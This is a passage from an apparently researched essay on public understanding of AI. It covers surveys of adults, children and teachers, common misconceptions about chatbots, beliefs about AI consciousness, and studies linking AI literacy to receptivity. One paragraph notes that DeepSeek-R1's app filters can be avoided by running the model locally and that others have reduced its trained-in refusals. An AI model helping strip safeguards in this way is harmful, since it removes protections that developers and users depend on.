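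Mishra suggests that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust its answers more than they should. This is plausible but untested, because Mishra doesn't compare how much people who answered the question differently trusted AI.

Other polling makes a strong version of the claim unlikely. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 21 per cent of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 76 per cent trusted it only some of the time or hardly ever. Even if everyone in the trusting 21 per cent also believed in the database, they would be fewer than half of the 45 per cent who held that belief, so most people who held it must have had limited trust in AI. This calculation is rough because the two polls asked different people seven months apart. It also does not rule out a weaker claim, that people who believe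 in the database trust AI somewhat more than others do.

People's stated trust in AI may also differ from how they use its answers. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 51 per cent said they used AI for research, far more than the share who mostly trusted it. Some of them may check the answers, and others may copy them despite saying they distrust AI.

The database belief may matter more for which mistakes people look for. Someone who pictures a database may well check for an old address or a wrong date, since databases can contain such errors, but has less reason to suspect that a source doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit that Lin discusses, the court record included citations of cases that AI had made up. To find out whether the belief makes people miss invented sources, researchers would have to ask people how chatbots work and then have the same people judge a set of answers,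 some with invented sources.

### When the answer key goes out of date

"Looking up the exact answer in a database" wrongly describes a language model working from its weights alone, but it is closer to the truth for the many chatbots that now search the web. Searching can make answers much more accurate. On FreshQA, a test of up-to-date factual knowledge, adding retrieved text improved the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent, according to Lin.

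Search engines now show AI summaries and people use chatbots to search, which blurs the line between the two. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 searches across 243 countries and found that Google's AI summaries had spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65 per cent of US adults came across such summaries at least sometimes. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University surveyed 239 users of language models, and 68 per cent said they used them to find facts quickly, "like a search engine".

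The database answer is not right even for a chatbot that searches the web. The chatbot's software finds pages that may not contain the answer, and the model can misstate what is on them. But some respondents who chose the database answer may have pictured a web search, while others may have pictured a huge table of stored questions and answers. The Searchlight question doesn't distinguish between these views. The right answer would have been clearer if the question had specified a chatbot with web search turned off.

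Some of the other wrong answers are also partly true. Almost a quarter of adults thought that AI learned to write because people typed in answers to millions of questions. That is wrong about pretraining but partly right about later training, which uses sample answers that people wrote. Another wrong answer, chosen by 21 per cent, was that chatbots follow a script. Many older customer-service chatbots did, so a respondent who had mostly used a bank's chatbot may have described it accurately.

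Questions about particular products go out of date fastest. For AI Literacy Lab's *How Americans see AI* (2023), researchers at Northeastern University asked 1,001 adults which version of ChatGPT was the latest available to the public. Twenty-one per cent chose GPT-4, the right answer at the time, and 3 per cent chose GPT-6, a wrong option the researchers had made up. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6, so anyone who reused the question with the old answer key would mark up-to-date answers wrong.

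On the same question, 64 per cent of respondents to the AI Literacy Lab survey chose "I don't know", which shows how much that option matters. The Searchlight shares for what AI does when it answers add up to 100 per cent without such an option. Some people who chose the database might have said they didn't know if they could, and a mistaken guess is easier to correct than a settled belief. Not knowing a version number is little evidence of how well someone understands AI. But in the Northeastern survey, 68 per cent agreed that, based on media reports, they understood how AI works, while only 30 per cent said they knew the sources of its training data.

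Older quizzes tested whether people could recognise AI. Around the time of ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center asked Americans which everyday products, such as spam filters and fitness trackers, used AI. Recognition also affects answers to other questions, such as how often people interact with AI. When Pew asked this, people with more education reported more frequent contact, which could mean that they use more AI or that they notice it more. Today recognition is a weak test of understanding. Most people in the Searchlight survey were wrong about how a chatbot works, even though nearly all of them knew what it does.

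### Lin's six misconceptions

In the Searchlight survey, the answer scored as correct is that AI guesses the next words, which is close to a common misconception. This answer accurately describes one step of the process, but as a complete account of what chatbots are, it becomes the slogan "just autocomplete", the first of six misconceptions that Lin analyses. According to Lin, each misconception starts from something true and then mixes up two or more things that are easy to confuse.

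| Misconception | What is true in it | What it mixes up |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete | Developers first train them to predict the next token | How developers train a model and what the finished product can do |
| They produce the average of the internet | Training fits the most common patterns in the text | The full range of possible replies and the replies that usual settings produce |
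| They just memorise their training text | They can reproduce some passages word for word | Patterns in the weights and stored copies of text |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights don't change during use, but a product may store notes | The weights, the current conversation and the product's files |
| Later training is a removable safety filter on a neutral model | Products do have separate filters that companies can remove | Changes to the weights and filters around the model |
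| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Being able to do a task and having beliefs, aims or experiences |

People who call a chatbot "just autocomplete" usually mean that it can't do much, but that doesn't follow from how it was trained. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which let a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model still predicted one token at a time, but some of those tokens formed database queries, and it could use the results. In mathematics, the AlphaEvolve system combined a language model with a program that scored its proposals. Across 67 problems, it found the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

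Believing that a chatbot thinks like a person is the opposite error to believing that it is "just autocomplete", but people make both errors in much the same way, by inferring too much from one real feature. In the first case, the chatbot's conversation is fluent and helpful, so people assume it has the other abilities a human who talked that way would have. They may expect a chatbot that has solved a hard problem to remember it tomorrow, or to hold the same opinion when the question is reworded. People who believe in "just autocomplete" may not expect it to solve the problem at all. Both groups will make bad predictions, so a test that penalises only human-like descriptions of AI, and accepts every dismissive one, would miss the second group's errors.

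It is hard to tell from people's words alone whether they hold the human-like view. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in the United States and India, people lacked words for what chatbots do, so they used "thinking" and "reading". The Searchlight questions used similar language, since their correct answer was that AI had "read" huge amounts of text.

Chatbots can produce more than an average, because the models behind them can also continue a text in rare ways. Their replies do often sound alike, though, which fits the idea that an average is all they can produce. A company chooses how its product picks among the possible continuations, and cautious settings make the results blander, as does training that rewards agreeable answers. People may like each result even when the results are alike. In one experiment that Lin cites, readers judged stories written with AI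 help to be more creative individually, but the stories were also more similar to one another.

People can check whether a model copied a particular passage from its training text. Models do reproduce famous texts and standard phrases, which is why publishers and privacy lawyers worry about copying. Lin argues that most output instead recombines patterns from many sources. A person who thinks of the model as a store of documents will look for the original of every sentence, and will probably overlook a paraphrase that borrows an argument without credit.

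Memory is confusing because a product can keep information in three places. Suppose a user mentions a daughter's nut allergy. During the conversation, the remark is part of the text the model works from. If the product saves a note, software can insert it into a new conversation a month later, and the chatbot will seem to have remembered. Neither of these changes the model's weights, but the company may also keep the conversation and use it to train a later model. "Does a chatbot learn from what you tell it?" is a poor true-or-false question because the answer depends on the kind of learning and on the company's policy.

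Later training changes a model itself rather than just adding a filter on top, as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows. In the company's own app, filters interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Anyone can avoid those filters by downloading the model and running it without the app, but the downloaded model still refuses some political questions because its developers trained the refusals into the weights. Other groups have reduced the refusals by training or editing the model further. The model wasn't neutral before the refusals were added either, because the first round of training already reflects what is in the data.

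Lin's paper analyzes concepts and doesn't measure how many people hold each misconception, and the Searchlight questions cover only some of them. The mistakes aren't limited to people who know little about AI. Lin finds five of the six in the AI policies of academic publishers and psychology associations. The publisher SAGE, for example, warns that a model whose training data stop at a certain year may have incomplete knowledge of a topic. That is true of the model's weights, but a product that searches the web may have access to this morning's news. The GLAT question about live financial trends is also based on the assumption that an AI product can use only its training data.

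### Beliefs about consciousness and intentions

Lin also states that current language models have no consciousness and no unified beliefs or intentions. Most AI researchers think it unlikely that today's systems are conscious, but they have no agreed way to test for it, and they disagree about future systems. Survey researchers can mark as wrong the belief that a model looks up its answers in a stored database, but they can't do the same for beliefs about AI consciousness.

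*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. Both groups answered the same questions. The survey defined subjective experience as having perceptions and feelings, such as hearing sounds or feeling pain, from a single point of view. The table shows the median probability, in per cent, that each group gave.

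| AI systems with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Exist now (2024) | 1 | 5 |
| Will exist by 2034 | 25 | 30 |
| Will exist by 2100 | 70 | 60 |
| Will never exist | 10 | 25 |

Compared with researchers, the public thought it more likely that AI will never have experiences, but the two groups' forecasts did not otherwise differ significantly. Forecasts varied far more within each group than between them. The standard deviation of forecasts for conscious AI by 2034 was about 32 percentage points in both groups, so each included many people who thought it very unlikely and many who thought it probable.

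Results like these can produce opposite headlines. A median of 5 per cent means that at least half of the public put the chance that AI already has experiences at 5 per cent or less, and at least half put it at 5 per cent or more. It is therefore equally true that most people see some chance of it. The public's average was higher, at 16 per cent, because a minority thought it quite likely. Dreksler and colleagues list Colombatto and Fleming (2024) among earlier surveys in which people doubted that current AI has experiences but didn't rule them out for the future.

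The public and researchers differed more on what AI could do without experiences. Most of the public thought AI would need experiences to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task in the survey that a majority of researchers thought required them. A person who holds the public's view and then reads a good long novel by an AI system has to conclude either that the system has experiences or that writing the novel didn't require them. Belief in conscious AI could therefore grow as systems improve, even if people learn nothing more about how they work.

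It is hard to ask people whether AI has intentions because the word is ambiguous. Someone who says yes might mean that the assistant wants things for itself, that it works towards whatever goal the user sets, or that the company behind it has plans for its customers. In a September 2025 survey reported in Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 37 per cent said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, 47 per cent said that it didn't and 16 per cent were unsure. Only 353 people answered, so the ten-point lead for "no" could be due to chance.

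## How children, students and adults describe AI in their own words

Researchers use open questions, drawings and interviews to learn how people describe AI in their own words, because multiple-choice questions show only which of the offered answers people prefer. The responses are more varied and more uncertain than test results suggest. Many people, especially children, write that they don't know what AI is.

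### What researchers had found by 2022

The best starting point is *Myths, mis- and preconceptions of artificial intelligence*, a review by Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues (2023) of 25 studies of school pupils, university students and teachers. The studies, selected from 591 records, had a median of 81 participants. The reviewers searched for studies in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so their results describe ideas about AI from before most people had used a chatbot of that kind. The table lists some of these ideas.

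| Idea | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do harm | It will take people's jobs | 6 |
| My own profession is safe | AI won't replace radiologists or teachers | 5 |
| AI is like a person | It is humanoid or imitates human behaviour | 5 |
| AI means a few familiar products | Robots, digital assistants or recommendations | 5 |
| AI thinks as people do | It works like the human brain | 3 |
| AI acts on its own | It carries out tasks without human input | 2 |
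| AI is a robot | It has arms, legs and feelings | 1 |
| AI is programming | Pupils define it as programming and robotics | 1 |
| AI is free of bias | It can be 100% objective | 1 |

The last column shows how many studies reported each idea, so an idea that a few pupils mentioned counts as much as one that most of a class shared.

Along with mistakes, the full list includes the correct idea that AI makes errors and several pairs of opposites, such as "AI works like the human brain" and "AI is nothing like the human brain".

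Students' belief that their own profession is safe resembles the polls in which people saw more danger for others than for themselves. Bewersdorff and colleagues suggest that this belief protects students from having to reconsider their choice of career. The Canadian medical students in one of the studies were less certain. About 32 per cent agreed that AI would particularly affect their chosen specialty and 35 per cent disagreed, while 68 per cent expected to need an understanding of AI in their careers.

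Later studies support the table's entries on robots and human-like minds, although how often people mention robots depends heavily on the task. They also report the idea, almost missing from the table, that AI follows rules that programmers wrote.

### Robots in definitions, drawings and pictures

*What Do Children Think About AI?* (Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher, AAAI 2026) reports on 233 pupils aged 9 to 12 in Cyprus. Between November 2023 and April 2024, the pupils defined AI in writing, drew an example of it and picked out the AI systems from eight pictures. Fewer than half said they knew what AI was.

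The same children did all three tasks, which is rare in such studies and lets us see how much the task affects the result. Robots appeared in 21 per cent of the definitions and 33 per cent of the drawings, and 85 per cent of the pupils chose the picture of a robot. A researcher using only one of these tasks could have concluded that about a fifth of the children associated AI with robots, or that most of them did.

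Choosing the robot wasn't a mistake, since many robots do use AI, and most of the pupils also chose the chatbot (172 of 233) and the robotic vacuum cleaner (168). The drawings are harder to interpret because some AI, such as a language model, has no shape to draw. Some children may have drawn a robot as a symbol they had learned from films and books, rather than because they thought AI looked like one. Many adults would similarly draw a light bulb to represent an idea.

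The differences between grades fit this explanation. Twenty-two per cent of fourth-graders drew a robot, compared with 38 per cent of both fifth- and sixth-graders. Kasinidou and colleagues suggest that the older pupils understood AI more deeply, but this is hard to reconcile with their calling the link with robots a misconception elsewhere in the paper. In the written definitions, the share who mentioned robots did not differ reliably between grades, but the share who wrote that they didn't know what AI was fell from 42 per cent in fourth grade to about 24 per cent in the next two. Older pupils had probably heard more about AI and picked up the common image of it as a robot.

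Some pupils' ideas about AI did not centre on robots. Sixteen described AI as a skill that people have, such as knowing how to use a computer properly. Others defined it as all electronic devices, and 42 picked the landline telephone as an example of AI. Twenty-two pupils named apps such as TikTok and Instagram, which use AI to choose what people see, but their answers alone don't show whether they knew this or thought that every app is AI.

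### How children think AI reaches an answer

Children say much less about how AI works than about what it looks like or does. In *Finnish 5th and 6th grade students' pre-instructional conceptions of artificial intelligence (AI)*, Mertala, Fagerlund and Calderon (2022) analysed the written answers of 195 pupils who had not yet had lessons on AI. Most were probably 11 or 12 years old. Hardly any mentioned that developers train AI on data. The pupils often described AI as human-like, and some thought it used sensors to gather information about its surroundings.

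In *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about artificial intelligence*, Mertala and Fagerlund (2024) examined how deep the pupils' misconceptions went. They also used answers from 195 fifth- and sixth-graders, apparently the same children as in the earlier paper, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

Saarela, Karimov and colleagues later put the Finnish questions to 73 students with an average age of 15, in *Conceptions of AI among K-12 Students in Azerbaijan*. The questions were what AI means, where it is, how it works, why people use it and which words go with it. The researchers used software to group the 365 answers by similarity into twelve topics. One was about robots, one was about AI acting by itself and one consisted of students saying they didn't know. Unlike the Finnish pupils, some of these students wrote about data and training.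 One thought that AI "uses all internet resources and brings us the most correct answer", which is close to the database belief that was common among American adults. Another wrote that AI was "invented in the Czech Republic", probably thinking of robots, since the word "robot" comes from a Czech play.

The difference between the two countries may not be due to age alone, because the Azerbaijani students also had different schooling and had to write at least two sentences per question. Longer answers give more chances to mention data. A topic could consist of as few as ten of the 365 answers, so an idea that appears as a topic isn't necessarily common.

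*Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) looks more directly at how children explain AI's abilities. At a university science event in the United States, 106 children from grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) solved puzzles made of coloured grids, working out a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new grid. Researchers use the same puzzles to test AI systems. Afterwards the children wrote down whether AI could solve the puzzles and, if so, how. The team sorted the answers into three kinds of explanation.

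| Explanation | Children | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: AI is clever by nature | 34 | "they are really smart" |
| Deductive: AI applies rules or knowledge it was given | 34 | "they are coded to be able to" |
| Inductive: AI learns patterns from data | 38 | "they need to be trained and have a really big data set" |

The deductive answers describe AI as a program that follows rules, an idea that Bewersdorff and colleagues had no category for. Many adults in the Searchlight survey gave a similar answer. Dangol and colleagues think children get this idea from coding, where a program follows only the instructions its author wrote.

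The deductive group includes some answers that don't describe hand-written rules. Some children said that AI depends on good instructions from the user, and one said it could solve the puzzles because "it has the entire web at its access". Some answers could also have gone into another group. The researchers classed "AI is programmed to recognize patterns in data" as inductive, although it also mentions programming. Most children wrote only a sentence or so, at a booth, about a question they may never have considered before, so the groups describe their answers better than any settled beliefs.

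Only three of the 106 children mentioned robots when they explained how AI reasons. Dangol and colleagues suggest that solving the puzzles may have led the children to think about AI more abstractly, or that chatbots may be replacing robots in children's idea of AI. The Cypriot results fit the first explanation better, because those pupils answered at least a year after ChatGPT's release and still produced plenty of robots. Asking how AI would solve a puzzle encourages children to describe a process rather than the physical thing they might picture if asked to draw AI.

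Before the main study, eight children designed puzzles that they thought would be easy for them and hard for AI. A nine-year-old asked how to start a relationship and offered "get to know each other" as one option, because "AI doesn't know about relationships". A seven-year-old boy wanted a circle built out of square pixels, expecting AI to insist on a perfectly round one. An eight-year-old wrote a riddle about using a baseball bat to escape from a box. The riddle depends on the double meaning of being "out" after three strikes. The children knew that intelligence involves more than calculation, but AI had already passed many of the limits they expected. Two of them also agreed that AI can't use Google, which was no longer true of chatbots with web search.

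### What changes with age

The American children explained AI's reasoning differently at different ages. The belief that AI is simply clever by nature became less common with each grade, and none of the children in grades 7 and 8 expressed it. Explanations based on patterns and data became more common, and by grade 7 they were the most common type. The link between grade and type of explanation was moderately strong and very unlikely to be due to chance.

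However, the two oldest grades included only 21 children. Even if one in ten children of that age still thought AI was clever by nature, a group of 21 would contain none of them about one time in nine. The belief is probably much rarer among older children, but it may not disappear.

The children's explanations of how AI reasons did not differ reliably with the kinds of AI they had used, such as chatbots, voice assistants or games. Experience with AI also made little difference among adults in the Searchlight survey.

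Older research dealt mostly with smart speakers and toys. In studies that Dangol and colleagues summarise, three- and four-year-olds tended to think responsive devices had feelings and intentions. Children aged 6 to 10 understood better what the devices could do but often judged their intelligence by their speed. In one survey, children aged 4 to 11 thought Amazon's Alexa, which talks, had more human-like thoughts and emotions than a Roomba vacuum cleaner. A later study found that children aged 5 to 12 saw generative AI mainly as a tool for making things. These findings are specific to the devices studied, so a child's view of a talking speaker in 2017 is a poor guide to what the same child would say about today's chatbots. But several children at the puzzle booth still judged intelligence by speed, arguing that AI must be able to reason because it is fast.

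Other ideas don't become less common as children get older. In the American study, both younger and older children held the view that AI does what programmers tell it to do, and this view is also common among adults. Robots appeared more often in the Cypriot drawings between the ages of 9 and 12. As children grow up, they seem to replace "I don't know" and "it's just smart" with more definite accounts, some of them inaccurate.

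Both studies compared children of different ages at a single time, so the older ones may have differed because of their lessons or phones rather than their age. The samples were also selective, since the American children had come to a science event and only seven of the 180 invited Cypriot schools took part. Lazarová and Zikl used a stronger design in the Czech Republic, where they held focus groups with 50 children aged 9 to 12 and surveyed 2,209 fifth-graders in May 2024.

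### Hopes and fears in a fifth-grade classroom

Children's worries about AI are more practical than those adults report in polls. *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes three lessons with 37 children aged 9 and 10 at one American school. About a quarter of them had used a chatbot before. Their teacher showed them what ChatGPT could do, and the children then wrote and drew ways such a system might help in their own lives.

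Some children wanted advice from AI, such as what to keep when tidying a bedroom. Some wanted a partner to read the other part in a play or join in a game when nobody was home. Others wanted to hand over a chore completely, and one girl hoped AI would do her homework so she could spend the time on hobbies and languages.

In the second lesson the same girl pointed out that someone who lets AI do the homework gets no practice. Her classmates predicted good homework marks but failed tests, followed by punishment. One imagined failed tests leading to unemployment and ended with "you will die of starvation because you did not graduate". The children assumed that AI's answers would be right, and they feared getting caught or becoming "dumb". Nobody in the published quotations mentions robots taking over or AI making things up.

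The lesson plan partly explains this. Before the children wrote about their fears, they tried six chatbots, one of them for homework, and received a worksheet about situations in which human judgement is better than AI. A worksheet like that encourages answers about relying on AI too much. Children who had first watched a science-fiction film might have written about something else. The study therefore shows that children of this age can have and explain these worries, but not which worries they have most often.

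In the third lesson, the children chose their own standards for rating the chatbots: accuracy, speed, clarity, creativity and friendliness. One child found a chatbot "almost like a real person", while another called it descriptive but "emotionless". Both were judging how it sounded, and their comments don't show whether they believed it could have emotions. None of the standards concerned people staying in control, even though, at most a few weeks earlier, the children had written about depending on AI.

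### Teachers' own misconceptions

Many teachers share these ideas, which they are supposed to correct. Eight studies in the 2023 review were about teachers. Some of these teachers couldn't explain terms such as machine learning, thought AI works like the brain, or had fears they couldn't specify.

The most detailed of these studies uses rating scales more than open answers. Antonenko and Abramowitz (2022), in *In-service teachers’ (mis)conceptions of artificial intelligence in K-12 science education*, asked 53 science teachers in the south-eastern United States to rate 36 statements in autumn 2021. The researchers scored the ratings from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more accurate views. The teachers scored well on whether AI is a passing fad (4.26) and poorly on whether it is expensive (2.19) or can learn on its own (2.49).

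This survey is the only source for the entry "AI is free of bias" in the 2023 review, and it supports the entry weakly. The teachers' average response to the statement that AI can be 100% objective was 3.23, slightly on the side of rejecting it. They more firmly rejected the claim that AI is infallible (3.96). They did tend to disagree that AI is "always biased". Antonenko and Abramowitz counted this as a mistake, but someone could reject the word "always" and still know that many AI systems are biased.

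Other items in the answer key are matters of opinion. The researchers scored agreement with "AI is dangerous" as a misconception and agreement with "AI presents no danger to humans" as an accurate view. Older teachers were more likely to call AI dangerous. The researchers reported this as a link between age and a misconception, but it is better described as a difference in outlook.

At least half of the teachers agreed that AI can learn on its own, and at least half agreed that it cannot learn without human input. Both statements are partly true, though they seem to conflict, because people choose the data and the goal and the program then adjusts its own weights. Some teachers may have had this in mind and others may have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable, but an interviewer could have asked them why they agreed.

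*(Mis)conceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (Bahr, 2026) gives a newer list of persistent ideas, based on research by Bahr and others. It includes the belief that AI decisions are objective, along with three beliefs that aren't in the 2023 review: that more data always makes AI better, that AI generalises from examples as people do, and that programmers know exactly how an AI system reached its conclusion. The last fits with the view that AI follows rules written by programmers, since people who wrote all the rules could presumably explain the result.

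Bahr's own corrections show how hard it is to decide what the correct answers about AI are. Bahr writes that the leading chatbots are "just stochastic parrots with good marketing", meaning that they only repeat patterns from their training text. That is very close to "just autocomplete", which Lin lists as a misconception. Bahr also calls every current AI system narrow and specialised and gives text generation as an example, which is a strange choice because text generation includes translation, programming and mathematical proof. A teacher who passed on these corrections would replace the belief that AI is more human than it is with a belief that it can do very little.

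### When ChatGPT talks nonsense

People reveal how they understand a machine when it does something unexpected. For *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) interviewed 20 people after exposing them to meaningless replies from a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. Participants with a background in computer science or regular experience of language models saw the replies as errors, while novices thought the model was acting of its own accord.

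The replies also changed how participants saw ChatGPT as a whole. It had seemed polite and soothing, but now it seemed like an unfamiliar "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to people. Because the novices took the replies as signs that the machine had a will of its own, rather than as errors, they had a reason to be afraid instead of a reason to try again.

This result is compatible with the finding that regular users know no more than others about how a chatbot works. A person can learn from experience that chatbots sometimes malfunction and still believe that they look up their answers in a database. The study can't establish that experience caused the calmer reaction, since people at ease with computers are more likely to become regular users. Its 20 participants are also too few to estimate how common each reaction is. Current chatbots produce outright gibberish much less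 often than GPT-3.5 did.

For *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 10,536 messages that 36 American undergraduates had exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. They looked for features of the conversations that predicted whether a student would return the following week. An apology from ChatGPT predicted a return more strongly than any other feature, including any kind of completed task. Replies in which ChatGPT said it couldn't do something were associated with less use.

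Ammari and colleagues explain this with an older theory that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to. On this account, a student who points out a mistake and gets an apology and a correction feels that the exchange has been put right. The pattern could also have another explanation, because ChatGPT usually apologised after a student had complained, and students who complain may already be more committed users. Even if the social explanation is correct, it concerns how students behave, and a student can respond well to an apology while knowing that ChatGPT isn't sorry.

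### What regular chatbot users say

Adults who use chatbots every week often compare them to people or libraries. The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI) interviewed such users in the United States and India, all of whom followed the news at least fairly closely. It asked them to share their screens and talk through what they were doing.

Some of these users described chatbots as "thinking" or "reading" only as shorthand. Others who used these words wrongly assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so its answer must match them. Many users took links as proof of accuracy and rarely opened them. One American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

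Interviewees often hovered over the chatbot's links to see which websites it had cited. This can help them spot an unreliable source, but it doesn't show them whether the chatbot has summarised a reliable one correctly.

The other common picture was a library. An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" of information that people had stored, and others in India described them as neutral collectors of material from many places. Some used chatbots to escape the bias of the news media, although those same media wrote much of what the models learn from. Two Americans expressed similar views, one because chatbots "don't have an opinion". These interviews are better evidence that some people believe AI is free of bias than the 2021 teacher survey is. They also suggest that people believe this because a library has no motive to mislead anyone. Other interviewees worried about bias,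 and one suspected that chatbots might promote products without saying so.

The word "thinking" is harder to judge than the library comparison. CNTI states that chatbots work from patterns, not reasoning, but developers now train some models to work through a problem in steps before they answer. Dangol and colleagues call these "large reasoning models". Some products display the word "thinking" while the user waits, so a person who uses it may be making a claim about the machine's mind or just repeating the word on the screen. It is more useful to ask what the person expects to follow from the word, such as whether they would trust a chatbot that "read" an article to report it correctly.

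Well over half of the interviewees remembered getting wrong information from a chatbot, though few could describe a case, and it hadn't discouraged them from using chatbots. They were more patient with chatbots than with news outlets, perhaps because they could ask a chatbot to correct itself. They checked answers mainly when the stakes were high, as with legal rights, or when an answer contradicted what they already believed. The second habit misses errors that agree with the user's opinion. They most often checked by asking another chatbot the same question, which works poorly when both have learned the same mistake from similar text.

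## Whether people who know more about AI view it more favourably

Some regular chatbot users trust chatbots because they mistakenly think of them as neutral libraries. Researchers who study public attitudes to science have long dealt with the opposite assumption, that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it. They call this, somewhat pejoratively, the deficit model. If it is right, people who know more about AI will view it more favourably, and teaching will win over many sceptics.

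Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, analysed 193 national surveys from 40 countries to see whether people who know more about science view it more favourably. The surveys measured knowledge with true-or-false questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and included questions about attitudes to science. Among people of the same age, sex and education, those who scored one standard deviation higher on knowledge were on average 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science. A simple correlation of 0.08 would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in attitudes.

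The link between general knowledge of science and views of science as a whole was stronger, at 0.14. It was close to zero for views of genetically modified food and slightly negative for environmental science. One question on the environment asked whether modern science will solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life", and a well-informed person can reject that without being hostile to science. An average near zero can also hide strong opinions. Allum and colleagues cite a British study in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology were often strongly for it or strongly against it.

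*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) later found a positive link in all of the 144 countries it covered except Morocco. Its measure of knowledge was crude, with only three questions, one of which asked people to rate how well they had understood a definition of science that an interviewer had just read out.

These results are a weak guide to views of AI because AI, like genetically modified food, is a particular technology. Some research on AI still starts from the deficit model. *Latent profiles of college students’ AI literacy*, for example, states that low AI literacy tends to make people uncertain and distrustful, and therefore resistant to AI.

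### Seven studies that found the opposite

In seven studies reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. Most people seem to expect the opposite. The paper also reports that 64 per cent of an online sample of 301 people thought that those who know more about AI want to use it more, and that all 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

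The researchers wrote a 25-question multiple-choice test on where companies use AI, how it works, how to use it well and how governments regulate it. They then had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT write a second test on the 17 competencies that Long and Magerko had listed. If both tests give similar results, those results are less likely to come from the quirks of one test. The table shows the correlation between knowledge and receptivity in each study, calculated from the published statistics.

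| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four statements, such as that AI products make life easier | −.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | How much of a writing assignment they would leave to a chatbot | −.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool in six months | −.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person in five tasks | −.32 |
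| 5 | 1,000 online participants | The same four statements as in Study 1 | −.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person in 26 tasks | −.19 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a person in ten tasks | Negative or positive, depending on the task |

Study 1 has the highest correlation but is the weakest evidence about individuals. Its measure of knowledge, an index from the company Tortoise Media, combines the number of people with AI job titles, programming activity and course-taking in each country. Its measure of receptivity came from an Ipsos poll in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. In countries where the index was twice as high, agreement with the poll's statements was about 6 percentage points lower, or about 4 after adjusting for life expectancy, schooling and income. But the index mainly reflects how many specialists a country has,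 and the general public there may know little about AI. A pattern across countries also may not hold among individuals within them.

In Study 2, students read a report written by ChatGPT, then chose how much they would use such a tool for four assignments of their own, including a poem and a history report. The options ranged from not using it to submitting its text unchanged. Students with lower scores would have left more of the work to the chatbot. The study didn't measure general ability, so these students may simply have found writing harder.

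Study 3 partly addressed this problem with a 20-question general knowledge test covering history, biology, geography and literature. People who did well on that test also tended to do well on the AI test (r = .51). But the link between AI knowledge and less frequent AI use was about as strong after adjusting for general knowledge, sex, enthusiasm for technology and desire for independence.

### The explanation that AI seems magical

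Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A person who knows that a program can find patterns in jokes doesn't need to credit it with a sense of humour. Someone who doesn't know this may be awed when the program predicts which joke people will laugh at, and may want to use it for that reason.

In Study 4, each extra correct answer was associated with a drop of 0.10 points in preference for AI on a seven-point scale. People with lower scores also agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", but seeing AI as magical accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of those points, so most of the link in that study needs another explanation.

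Study 5 added questions about awe, fear and AI's abilities. People with lower scores felt more awe, but they also thought AI was less capable and were more afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete. The result for fear fits the deficit model, though the correlation was only about −.11. A person can be afraid of AI and still want to use it, so whether informed people are "more favourable" depends on whether a researcher measures fear or willingness to use AI.

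If magic explains the link, it should be weaker for tasks that people already expect a machine to do. In Study 6, participants chose between AI and a person for tasks such as predicting how funny a joke is, hiring employees and recommending a romantic partner. As predicted, knowledge of AI made less difference for tasks that other people had rated as objective or as needing fewer human qualities.

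Study 7 tested this more directly by randomly assigning participants to one of two sets of tasks from the same fields. One set seemed to need human qualities and included writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, while the other included checking a news outlet's facts and sources. Five more correct answers went with a rating of AI about 0.6 points lower on the seven-point scale for tasks like the opinion piece, and about 0.4 points higher for tasks like fact-checking.

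People in Study 7 were randomly assigned the tasks they judged, so the study is good evidence that the kind of task changes the link between knowing about AI and viewing it favourably. It is weaker evidence that seeing AI as magical explains this, because it didn't measure that perception. People who know more about AI may just have different views about which jobs suit a machine.

### The reanalysis of Study 3

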